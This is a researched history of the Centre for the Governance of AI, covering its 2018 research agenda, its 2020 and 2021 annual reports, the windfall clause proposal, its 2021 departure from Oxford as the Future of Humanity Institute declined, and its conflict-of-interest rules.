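# GovAI's annual reports for 2020 and 2021 and its move out of Oxford

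## What GovAI was and which questions it set itself

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that studies how governments, companies and international bodies should deal with advanced artificial intelligence. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started it as a small group at Yale University in 2016. It became a named centre at the University of Oxford in 2018 and left the university in 2021. Its 2020 annual report therefore covers its last full year at Oxford, and its 2021 report covers the year it left.

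AI governance is the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use advanced AI. By "advanced", Dafoe (2018) meant systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, he distinguished governance from AI safety, the technical work of making AI systems safe and beneficial. Governance concerns whether the people doing that work have the incentives, time, training and organisational backing to do it well. For example, a laboratory has a governance problem if its engineers know how to test a model properly but their managers allow them only a week because a rival is about to launch.

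### From Yale to Oxford

At Oxford, GovAI was based in the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed in 2024. FHI's staff worked on large questions about the future of civilisation, including existential risk, the risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving FHI researcher, recalls in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute tended to pick up neglected topics early, shelter them until a field had formed, and then let them go. AI became a main topic after 2009, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014).

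GovAI dates its history from 2016, at Yale. Around 2017 the work was moving to FHI, under the name Governance of AI Program, while Dafoe kept his post at Yale. When Dafoe (2017) spoke at a conference in Boston, the host introduced him as an assistant professor at Yale and a research associate at FHI. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that almost a dozen people had recently come together as the Center for the Governance of AI. The agenda of August 2018 still used both names, with the centre on its title page and the programme in a footnote. In its annual report for that year, GovAI counted five full-time researchers, plus affiliates (researchers attached to the group, usually with jobs elsewhere), and said it had chosen the new name partly to signal growth.

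Markus Anderljung joined in 2018 as a project manager, sharing one and a half full-time posts with Jade Leung, and was head of policy by the end of 2021. Ben Garfinkel had been a researcher with the group almost from the start, writing on cryptography and, with Dafoe, on whether new weapons favour attackers or defenders. In its annual report for 2021, GovAI introduced Garfinkel as acting director and Dafoe as president.

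### The 2018 agenda

Dafoe drafted the research agenda in July 2017 and released the first full version in August 2018. He concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes. He wrote more about risks than opportunities, partly because risks often need attention earlier and markets are less likely to deal with them. He worried most about totalitarian rule that AI makes very hard to overthrow, war between great powers, powerful AI systems that do not share human values, and a slow loss of values as those who hold on to them lose out to competitors.

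He divided the field into three clusters and compared them to parts of planning a city. The "technical landscape" corresponds to facts about materials, such as the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" corresponds to the quarrels between developers, residents and businesses. "AI ideal governance" corresponds to the master plan they might agree on if they could cooperate.

In the technical cluster, Dafoe asked whether many powerful capabilities will arrive at nearly the same time or one after another, and how far performance rises with computing power, data and training time. He also asked how much safety each extra unit of money, talent or testing time produces, a relationship he called the safety production function. He suggested that preventing catastrophe might add 1 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a system if safety is easy, 10 to 100 percent in the middle case, and more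 than 100 percent if it is hard. Existing institutions may cope if safety is cheap and a small lead over rivals is worth little. But if safety is expensive and a small lead is worth a great deal, every developer has a reason to skimp on safety, and Dafoe thought the remedy might have to be drastic.

The politics cluster covers domestic affairs, trade and war. One question is whether autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress a population without the consent of army officers. Others are whether countries will undercut one another's taxes to keep AI companies, and under what circumstances a state would start to treat AI research as a matter of national security and close it off. Another is whether a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small. Dafoe called the usual answer, yes, plausible but in need of testing.

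He came closest to an answer on international agreements. He listed six conditions that make them more likely and judged four to be unfavourable for AI: agreement on what counts as compliance, ease of checking it, the harm from being cheated, and the temptation to cheat. He was more hopeful about the other two, a shared sense of danger and a tolerable relationship between the parties, since in 2018 he considered relations between China and the West fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. He then described four possible international bodies of increasing strength, from one that would only set safety standards to one that would develop the dangerous technology itself and hold a monopoly on it. He thought setting safety standards was almost certainly worth doing.

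The questions about ideal governance are old ones in political theory: what values different peoples share, what the least intrusive arrangement is that could still stop a dangerous project, and how a powerful global institution can avoid capture by a tyrant or a majority. Dafoe conceded that this was the least developed part of the agenda. *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of his slides from his years between Yale and FHI, had nearly the same three clusters, with the last called simply "AI governance".

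Dafoe deliberately left the questions in the agenda unranked. He told researchers to weigh importance, tractability, neglect and their own advantages, then offered a simpler rule, which was to start with the question that interested them most. That is sensible advice for a scattered community of scholars, but it makes the agenda a poor standard for judging GovAI, because almost any competent study of AI and politics fits somewhere in it.

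### How the research was supposed to help

Two years later, in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe (2020) gave a reason for working so broadly. He wrote chiefly for longtermists, people who give great weight to how present choices affect the far future. His theory of impact, an account of how research is supposed to lead to better decisions, covers both what to study and what good it does to study it.

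Dafoe started from uncertainty about what advanced AI will be like and described three pictures of it. In the superintelligence picture, one or a few artificial agents come to far outthink humans. In the ecology picture, many systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies, have combined abilities that exceed ours. In the third picture, AI is a general purpose technology like steam power or electricity, and even mundane versions change wages, policing and the balance of military power.

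In the first picture, someone could usually have averted the disaster just before it happened by not switching the system on. In the other two, much of the risk is what Dafoe called structural. The combustion engine, for example, brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and it is hard to name anyone who could have prevented them by behaving better. Better sensors and software for reading satellite images could similarly expose one country's nuclear forces to another and make a first strike more tempting, without any accident or malice.

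If the danger is spread over many scenarios, so are the chances to reduce it. Nobody knows which picture is right, so the community should have diverse expertise, with people who specialize in antitrust law, nuclear command or machine learning, and should keep them talking to one another. Dafoe wanted a "Metropolis" with dense links to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an "Island".

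Dafoe granted that the more someone expects a sudden, self-improving superintelligence fairly soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. His case for breadth therefore persuades only readers who share his doubts about that scenario. For other readers, he added that conditions such as great-power rivalry or a decline in democratic debate may not destroy anyone by themselves but can make the final danger worse, much as smoking raises the risk of cancer.

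At some point a chief executive, a general or a diplomat will make an important decision. Research done beforehand can help by creating "assets" in the form of technical solutions, strategic insights, and competent advisers with the standing and contacts to be heard. Dafoe contrasted this with what he called the product model, in which the value of research lies in the written answer, as the value of vaccine research lies mostly in the vaccine. He guessed that about 80 percent of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product. The larger part comes from field-building, which means bringing people into the field, training them and connecting them. For instance, a young researcher's paper on export controls might go unread, but writing it could still teach the researcher the subject, show an employer what they can do, and put a better-informed person in a ministry five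 years later.

Dafoe's main example was international control of AI. He predicted that any blueprint drawn up many years ahead would almost certainly fail, but thought that drawing it up would leave people better prepared. He pointed to the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the danger. But the negotiations depended on Soviet and American bluffs, technical details of bomb-making and the temperaments of a few officials, none of which Wells could have planned for. Dafoe argued that it would have helped to have a range of experts on hand whom the powerful already trusted.

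The main weakness of this reasoning is that almost any output can count as useful. A paper nobody read can be said to have trained its author, a seminar to have built a network, and a topic that came to nothing to have been a reasonable hedge. The 80 percent figure is Dafoe's estimate, and he gave no calculation for it.

He anticipated part of the objection. He wrote that a portfolio still needs priorities, and that choosing them becomes harder once you stop assigning zero weight to most subjects. He also thought that the best way to build a field may still be to insist on good research. Governments justify spending on basic science by the skills and companies that come out of it, yet they award the grants on scientific merit. An outsider can therefore check the quality of the papers, since weak ones are unlikely to earn anybody authority. In a footnote, he allowed that written answers grow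 more valuable as particular problems become urgent and well defined, so their absence should become harder to excuse over time.

These replies help, but they leave the theory hard to test. Dafoe named no result that would show the approach failing, and he didn't propose tracking, for example, how many trained researchers went on to advise a government or whether their advice changed anything. His nuclear example also suggests that expertise close to power may be necessary but far from sufficient. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the most serious American plan of 1946, had first-rate technical experts behind it, but international control still failed.

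### Projects someone could start

The third document, *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), is more practical. It collects eighteen project proposals from people at GovAI, where Alexis Carlier was head of strategy. It went online in June 2021, the month the group became independent, according to the *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry on the EA Forum. (The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good.) In the post introducing the list, Anderljung and Carlier wrote that they meant it for junior researchers wondering what to work on. Some ideas would take a few months, others a doctorate or longer. Anderljung and Carlier did not present the ideas as top priorities, and each represents only the view of the person who wrote it.

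The new questions were narrower than Dafoe's from 2018, most clearly where the subjects overlapped. Dafoe had asked in general terms what could be done about inequality, while the economist Anton Korinek suggested working out how a single application, such as warehouse robots or a customer-service chatbot, affects workers. Dafoe had also asked whether countries can capture the returns on their own AI investments. On that subject, Anderljung proposed a literature review on what a national champion is worth, using Airbus as a test case, and roughly estimated the whole commercial aircraft market at $100 billion a year, or about half a percent of American or European output.

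Several proposals include a research method. Toby Shevlane wanted someone to interview the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to find out whether criticism from researchers had forced a change in its rules. In 2020 the conference had required authors to discuss the wider impact of their work, and in 2021 it replaced the requirement with a checklist. Jeffrey Ding proposed studying military accidents in which the software worked as designed. One example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The official investigation found no fault in the ship's combat system, but the crew had to call up key information on smaller screens in the middle of a crisis.

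Computing power, or compute, has four entries, more than any other subject. Anderljung reasoned that compute is easier to govern than talent or ideas because data centres take up space and electricity, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. The questions include whether governments should give academics access to compute or just money to spend as they see fit, whether cloud companies should have to know who their large customers are and what they are running, and whether the United States should restrict China's access to advanced chips. Anderljung's hunch was that the US government should keep its control over the supply but use it sparingly, though he doubted that American politicians would be so restrained.

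The list also includes an entry on mind-reading technology, which is as speculative as anything from 2018. Anderljung warned that the subject leaves a lot of room for snake oil, and thought a PhD in a relevant field would probably help. None of the eighteen proposals addresses which values a global system should serve, so the list added little to the cluster that Dafoe had called the least developed.

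The historian Waqar Zaidi proposed studying whether the experts who advised the US government on nuclear strategy between 1945 and the end of the 1950s, many of them at the RAND Corporation, changed what it did, and through which channels. Zaidi wrote that the result should change how much influence AI governance researchers expect to have. The project would need little beyond published books and memoirs, though a trip to American archives might help.

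## The report for 2020, written at Oxford

GovAI wrote its annual report for 2020 while it was still part of FHI. The report opens with a short letter from Dafoe, who repeats his argument for a diverse portfolio of expertise and adds that the group's work covers only a small fraction of the problem. Most of the rest is a list of publications with a few sentences on each. The report then covers the year's webinars and workshops, lists work by affiliates separately, and ends with two paragraphs on staff and plans.

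GovAI now had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. It listed two major reports, 15 academic publications, a syllabus on AI and China, and five opinion articles or blog posts for the year. Dafoe thanked three funders: Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism; the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies; and the European Research Council, which pays for academic research in the EU. The report doesn't give the sums, but in its report for 2018 GovAI had mentioned £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy for FHI as a whole and $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute.

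### Growth since 2018

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core researchers | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Affiliates and collaborators | no figure | 16 | 21 |
| Major reports | no separate figure | 1 | 2 |
| Academic publications | no separate figure | 9 | 15 |
| Fellows | none | 5 | 7 |

For 2018, GovAI reported only a total of "over 10 research outputs". The fellowship, a programme for people new to the field, began in 2019, when GovAI received more than 250 applications for five places. In 2020 GovAI took seven fellows and reported an acceptance rate of around 5 percent, which implies about 140 applicants, far fewer than the year before.

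The publication figures overstate the growth. GovAI's list of main publications for 2020 has 17 entries, but five of them were already in the 2019 report. These five were among six papers from the group that an academic conference on AI, ethics and society had accepted in time for that report, though it did not meet until February 2020. GovAI listed them once on acceptance and again on publication. They are the windfall clause paper, a survey of American opinion, and papers on data efficiency, on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, and on near-term versus long-term risks. The 2020 list also includes a chapter on superintelligent AI by Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, which GovAI had listed in 2018 under a different title.

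The 2019 figures have the same problem. GovAI's list for that year reaches nine academic publications only with the six conference papers, and two of the other three had appeared in the 2018 report as manuscripts. Suppose we count each work once, in the year GovAI first listed it. Then the total of reports and academic publications is eight for 2019 and 11 for 2020, instead of ten and 17. Output per core researcher hardly changed. (This is a little harsh on the windfall clause, because the full report on it, much longer than the conference paper, came out only in 2020.)

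Four of the 11 new works aren't about AI. One argues that votes for women help explain why democracies rarely fight each other, two are about threats and provocation between states, and one is about tracing genetically engineered pathogens to their makers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, also among the 11, has 59 authors, including three GovAI researchers and six affiliates. GovAI acknowledged in a note that OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, led that work.

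### The windfall clause

GovAI's most concrete proposal of the year came from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which suggested that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of their profits if AI ever makes them richer than any company in history. The paper's rough threshold was annual profits of 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The companies would sign the contract with a "distributor", an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the good of humanity at large.

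The amount due would work like income tax, with rates that rise by bracket. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. In the report's main example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It pays:

- nothing on the first $268 billion;
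- 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion;
- 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only existing firm that would have reached even the 1 percent bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration and expected a final version to differ.

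O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that signing could earn a company goodwill among customers, help it recruit researchers who care about social responsibility, and lower its risk of hostile regulation or expropriation. They also argued that signing would cost very little, because the windfall would probably never come. In a shorter conference paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) gave the company in the example a 1 percent chance of earning its $5 trillion, assumed that it would then owe the same sum every year forever, and discounted those payments at 10 percent a year. They put the expected cost at about $649 million in present value. The ordinary formula with the same inputs gives closer to $1 billion. Either sum is modest for a promise that covers all future years, given that the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away about $414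 million in that year alone.

The legal argument also depends mainly on the low expected cost. American directors must act in the interests of their corporation, but courts give them wide latitude over donations and judge a decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, then worth about $100 million, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought in more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay if anyone had known the outcome.

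The clause is cheap for a company's shareholders, and easy for its directors to defend in court, only while a windfall looks very unlikely. Companies therefore have to sign before anyone can tell which of them are most likely to owe money.

O'Keefe and colleagues took two other objections seriously. The first was that governments should simply tax windfall profits. They agreed that taxation might be better overall, but replied that a clause needs the consent of only a few companies, not a political majority, and could send money across borders, which national taxes mostly don't. The second was that companies would find ways around the contract. They thought careful drafting could prevent some of that, but the clause probably couldn't stop a firm determined to break its word. OpenAI, a potential signatory, helped fund the work, and Cullen O'Keefe had an OpenAI address by the time it came out.

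Companies did not adopt the windfall clause. In May 2020, AABoyles (2020) asked forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, whether one would do so, with a deadline of 2025. The question resolved to "no". OpenAI did have a similar arrangement, a cap on investors' profits, with the excess going to its nonprofit parent. But according to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the attorneys general of Delaware and California conditionally allowed OpenAI to drop the cap.

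Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, made a newer pledge in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It announced a fund that will receive 5 percent of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. As with the windfall clause, the public's share can grow with the company, but the board decides on each increase. The fund is also a wholly owned subsidiary, so no outside distributor has a contract it could enforce. In *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), an accounting professor said the move was more an intention for the future than an act now.

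Others are no longer waiting for companies to volunteer. Bernie Sanders, a US senator, introduced a bill in June 2026 to give the American public half ownership of the largest American AI companies. McNeal (2026) reported in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* that the resulting fund might be worth $7 trillion and pay everyone in the country about $1,000 from its first annual dividend. That would raise far more than the clause would, but only for one country.

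The idea has had more success among researchers and advocates. GovAI said it inspired a programme on shared prosperity at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits. The original report also sketched a "Windfall Trust" to pay the money out. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes an attempt to design such a trust, with everyone on earth owning a share. By late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. Judging by CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast interview with its chief executive, the nonprofit now works mainly on preparing governments and societies for AI's economic effects. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) still mentions the trust as one of the more ambitious options.

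GovAI returned to the subject after leaving Oxford. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis treated pledges to share profits above a threshold as one of several options, alongside cheaper access to AI systems and shared computing power. They warned that companies may resist giving up profits, and that money alone may not help countries that want to build their own AI.

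Some theorists have suggested a different use for the clause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is a mathematical model of a race in which the first developer to deploy very advanced AI takes nearly everything, so each is tempted to deploy before its system is safe. In the model, the temptation disappears if the rivals split the gains equally, and a windfall clause is presented as a way to arrange that. But the 2020 clause would pay humanity at large, not the losing company, and in the $5 trillion example it would redistribute less than a tenth of the profits, so a clause would have to be much more demanding to slow a race.

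### Cooperative AI

Dafoe wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* mostly with researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Much of the best-known work on game-playing AI had been about contests such as chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but in most dealings between people, companies and states, both sides can gain by cooperating. Two drivers on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, and two countries in an arms race might both prefer to spend less. Dafoe and his co-authors wanted AI researchers to treat the ability to find and keep such bargains as a research problem in its own right.

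"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" divides cooperation into four abilities. An agent has to understand what others want and are likely to do, communicate with them, make commitments they will believe, and work within institutions, such as rules or reputations, that reward cooperation. For example, two AI systems negotiating a delivery contract might both see that a deal is possible but fail to reach it because neither can show that it will keep its side. Better cooperation can also harm others, as when pricing programs learn to cooperate with one another and keep prices high for customers.

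GovAI helped to organise a workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS in 2020, and the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) followed. According to *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025), in 2024 the foundation awarded £657,000 in new grants, chose 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applicants, and ran a contest at NeurIPS that drew 197 participants. It also argued for attention to the risks of interacting AI systems during the consultation on the EU's code of practice for AI.

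This is the clearest case in the 2020 report of a paper that led to a field with its own money and recruits, as Dafoe's theory of impact would predict. Whether AI systems now cooperate any better because of it is a separate question. Tilli acknowledged that many grants were for unfinished projects and that the foundation could so far report mostly on its activities. One of its measures of success is that 74 percent of summer school participants said they felt more motivated to work in the field, but people who sign up for a summer school are not a neutral sample.

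### Strategic assets

Governments often call a technology "strategic" when they want to subsidise it or keep it from a rival. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe asked when the label is justified, meaning when an asset deserves attention from the highest levels of the state. They argued that a strategic asset must be important and also have large effects that markets and individual government agencies won't handle well by themselves, and that those effects must matter to the country's rivalry with others. Bread is important but not strategic, because bakers have every reason to supply it without high-level government help.

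Ding and Dafoe described three ways this can happen. In the first, an early lead builds on itself, as in industries where high entry costs and long experience protect the leading firms. In the second, a technology works like infrastructure and benefits many other industries, so its inventors receive only part of its value and invest too little. In the third, a country depends on a supply that a foreign government could cut off and that has no good substitute. They applied the theory to a British jet engine of the 1950s, the technological rivalry between the United States and Japan in the late 1980s, and AI.

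The theory can help a government choose a policy that fits its particular worry. If the worry is dependence on foreign chips, the government can stockpile them or find a second supplier without holding back another country's research. GovAI hoped the paper would steer policymakers away from needlessly hostile industrial policy. But AI as a whole plausibly fits all three descriptions, so an official who wants to call it strategic can find support in the paper too. The theory is more useful when applied to a particular chip or dataset.

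### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, by Andrew Trask, Garfinkel, Dafoe and two others, is closer to computer science. Trask and his co-authors argued that careful design can often allow sensitive data to be used for a useful purpose while blocking other uses, a goal they called structured transparency. This would avoid the choice people usually assume they must make between using the data and keeping it private.

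It has five components. Suppose that a researcher wants to use a hospital's records to find out whether a drug harms the heart.

- **Input privacy:** the researcher's program can analyse the records without the researcher seeing them.
- **Output privacy:** nobody can work back from the published result to an individual patient.
- **Input verification:** the researcher can check that the hidden records are genuine.
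- **Output verification:** the hospital and the researcher can both check that the program ran the analysis they had agreed on.
- **Flow governance:** nobody can change these arrangements alone, for instance to sell the results to an insurer.

The paper also names three obstacles. The first is copying, because someone who has a copy of the data can use it for anything. The second is bundling, as when proving your age with a driving licence also reveals your address. The third is recursive oversight, the problem of who watches the watchers. Trask and his co-authors thought these obstacles were less fundamental than they look, and gave examples from open research, energy management and credit scoring. They also discussed how people might misuse the tools.

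### Policy engagement in 2020

Toby Shevlane, Garfinkel and Dafoe brought structured transparency to a wider audience with a *Washington Post* article about apps that warn people who have been near someone with COVID-19. Such an app can report everyone's movements to a central database, or phones can exchange random codes and check for matches themselves, so that no authority needs a map of who met whom. Shevlane and his co-authors argued that the right design could make an app both effective and private. GovAI did not record any government changing its app as a result.

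GovAI's main contact with a government was its response to the European Commission's White Paper on AI, the consultation document that preceded the EU's AI Act. The Commission had proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI, covering areas such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, and called this part of its plan an "ecosystem of trust". Stefan Torges, Anderljung and the GovAI team focused their recommendations on that part and on related international efforts. They believed such measures could reduce the risks of AI to Europeans' safety and rights. GovAI described the submission in three sentences of its annual report, without naming any specific change it had requested or mentioning the Commission's reaction.

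GovAI was more active with AI researchers. When NeurIPS introduced its short-lived requirement for impact statements, Anderljung, Dafoe, Shevlane and four others, including Jan Leike of OpenAI, published a guide to writing them. GovAI reported over 14,000 views of the guide, compared with roughly 12,000 abstracts submitted to the conference. That suggests many authors at least looked at it, though page views can't show whether it improved anyone's statement. Members of the group then helped run a NeurIPS workshop on the broader impacts of AI research and wrote an article about the requirement for *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

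GovAI seems to have had, if anything, less direct contact with officials in 2020 than in 2019, when Ding and Helen Toner, an affiliate, testified to the US Congress about AI in China. Most of the public events in the 2020 report are academic webinars. In one, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Diane Coyle and Daron Acemoğlu discussed the pandemic and AI's effects on the economy. In January GovAI hosted a workshop on AI and international stability with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

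### Plans for 2021

GovAI listed only three plans for the coming year: to continue the fellowship, to engage with PhD researchers "primarily in Oxford", and to hire more researchers. It had announced the same three plans for 2020 in nearly the same words. It set no research priorities or targets for policy work and did not mention leaving the university.

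## Why and how GovAI left Oxford in 2021

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, which prompted GovAI's departure from Oxford. The university told the group that he could not hold posts at both. In the announcement, which Anderljung posted on the EA Forum, GovAI explained that its status as an Oxford research centre depended on such a dual appointment. It decided to become an independent nonprofit instead.

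Anderljung added that the group had already thought about setting up a nonprofit for longtermist work on AI governance, mainly because it expected much lower administrative overhead and more room for new activities. He said most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. The 2020 report supports this, since 21 of the 30 people GovAI counted that year were affiliates and collaborators.

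GovAI's current website gives a shorter account, that it left Oxford "in order to become" an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the American tax status for charities. This account omits DeepMind and the university's refusal, so the outcome looks like the original purpose. It also merges leaving Oxford with becoming a 501(c)(3), although GovAI had no 501(c)(3) organisation of its own until 2024.

Sandberg gave a third explanation in his history of FHI. He wrote that GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the administration of the Philosophy Faculty, which housed FHI. The announcement is better evidence of what prompted the departure, since Anderljung wrote it at the time and described a specific refusal. But he also had a reason to be tactful about Oxford, because several FHI staff members who hoped to join the new organisation, including Garfinkel,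 still needed the university's approval.

### FHI's dealings with the university

FHI's experience suggests that the phrase "administrative overhead" understated the problem. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. An administrator jokingly named that amount of work "the Oxford". According to Sandberg, the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020. A large part of the £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy stayed unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and then stopped hiring altogether.

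*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, describes how this affected one project. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a COVID-19 forecasting effort during the first wave and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered a grant, partly to pay for outside software engineers, but the university found it too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened.

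GovAI had planned to hire more researchers in 2021, so a freeze would have affected it directly. Sandberg also recalled that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. That would have made it hard to replace Dafoe with another political scientist. GovAI left when it did because of the job offer, and these restrictions probably explain why it didn't look for a new director at Oxford instead.

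FHI was partly to blame for its troubles. Sandberg conceded that it had put too little effort into university politics and had made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford. Ough reported that the university rebuked staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional group in the same faculty, was still running when FHI closed.

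Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who worked at FHI. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with a general statement about reviewing its research structures.

FHI stayed at Oxford and shrank. Its staff discussed moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university, but they valued the connection with Oxford. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996, and the university suspended him while it investigated. It concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute and had denied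 any link to the email. He said he wished he had shut FHI down himself in 2019 or 2020.

### The new organisation

In the announcement, Anderljung wrote that Dafoe would stay on as a co-leader. But by the relaunch, Garfinkel was running GovAI as acting director, while Dafoe, as president, advised the organisation and collaborated on research. Dafoe also headed DeepMind's team for long-term AI strategy and governance.

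The break with the university was less complete than it sounds. Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and ran its AI governance team. GovAI worked from Trajan House in Oxford, the same building as FHI, and did not move its British office to London until 2025. (The two groups lived under different rules even there. As university employees, FHI's staff weren't allowed to use the building's nap room.)

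GovAI set up an advisory board with five members:

- Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy;
- Allan Dafoe;
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur;
- Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI;
- Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

McCauley and Toner also sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. So at the relaunch, three of the five advisers had formal roles at companies whose conduct GovAI might want to study.

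GovAI was not yet a legal entity. It relied on fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity holds a project's money and takes legal responsibility for it. Its sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, a British charity that later documents call Effective Ventures. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2024 gives "Centre for Effective Altruism" as the charity's former name. That name now belongs to just one of the charity's projects, which runs conferences and supports local groups. The charity's other projects included the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and, until late 2024, GovAI.

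GovAI raised $3.8 million for the coming years, about as much as it would spend in 2023 alone. In its report for 2021, GovAI thanked five sources of money:

- Open Philanthropy;
- the Center for Emerging Risk Research;
- the Long-Term Future Fund;
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund;
- an unnamed donor who gave through an organisation called Effective Giving.

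Open Philanthropy was the most important of GovAI's funders and later accounted for most of the money GovAI had received since leaving Oxford. It made a grant in December 2021 and later added $19,200 for a research assistant. The Long-Term Future Fund was a project of the charity that sponsored GovAI.

### Could GovAI study regulation impartially?

A commenter on the announcement, Ofer, asked whether GovAI would keep studying how states regulate AI companies. Regulation can affect the share price of Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind. Ofer argued that if a DeepMind employee helped to lead GovAI, GovAI would have a severe conflict of interest in what it did, or avoided doing, about regulation. Ofer quoted questions from GovAI's research agenda about when the state should step in and what legal tools it could use to control AI companies.

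Ofer had also claimed that Alphabet has a legal duty to try to maximise its share price, but later withdrew the claim as somewhere between inaccurate and wrong. The argument doesn't depend on that claim, because people who work for a company usually want it to do well, whatever duties its directors have.

Anderljung agreed that the issue mattered and said that GovAI would continue to study regulation. He wrote that its policy work had so far been fairly cautious and had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. GovAI had not settled its rules on conflicts of interest, but he expected three things to help. Neither industry, government nor academia would have a majority on the board. People with a clear conflict would stay out of the decision concerned, for example if GovAI ranked AI laboratories by how responsible they were. Most of GovAI's collaborators would have employers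 elsewhere.

Only the first two of these address the objection. An outside employer makes a researcher less dependent on GovAI, but that employer may be an AI company, as it was for O'Keefe, an affiliate who worked at OpenAI. The cautious record is not very reassuring either, because a group that rarely says whether companies need more regulation is close to what Ofer was worried about.

In a later policy, GovAI asked all team members and affiliates to recuse themselves from decisions in which they had a moderate or strong conflict of interest. It also asked those with a strong conflict not to offer opinions that could bias the decision. Garfinkel had the final say on most matters, and Dafoe chaired the advisory board. GovAI acknowledged that dual roles like Dafoe's needed careful attention.

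The policy also said that GovAI did not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations and would refuse any gift it believed might compromise its independence or accuracy. Ofer had welcomed an earlier version of these rules but wanted a lasting ban on company money, because even the hope of a future donation can influence an organisation. Ofer also pointed out that GovAI would have to judge for itself which gifts were compromising, at a time when it might badly want the money.

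These rules work best when there is a specific decision for someone to stay out of. If GovAI ranked the safety practices of DeepMind and its rivals, Dafoe would take no part. But if nobody at GovAI ever proposed a study of whether Google should have to sell DeepMind, there would be no decision for anyone to recuse themselves from, and an outsider could not tell whether Dafoe's position was part of the reason no one had proposed it.

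The ban on company donations also left GovAI free to work with researchers employed by AI companies and to take money from individuals who had invested in such companies. Tallinn, for instance, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

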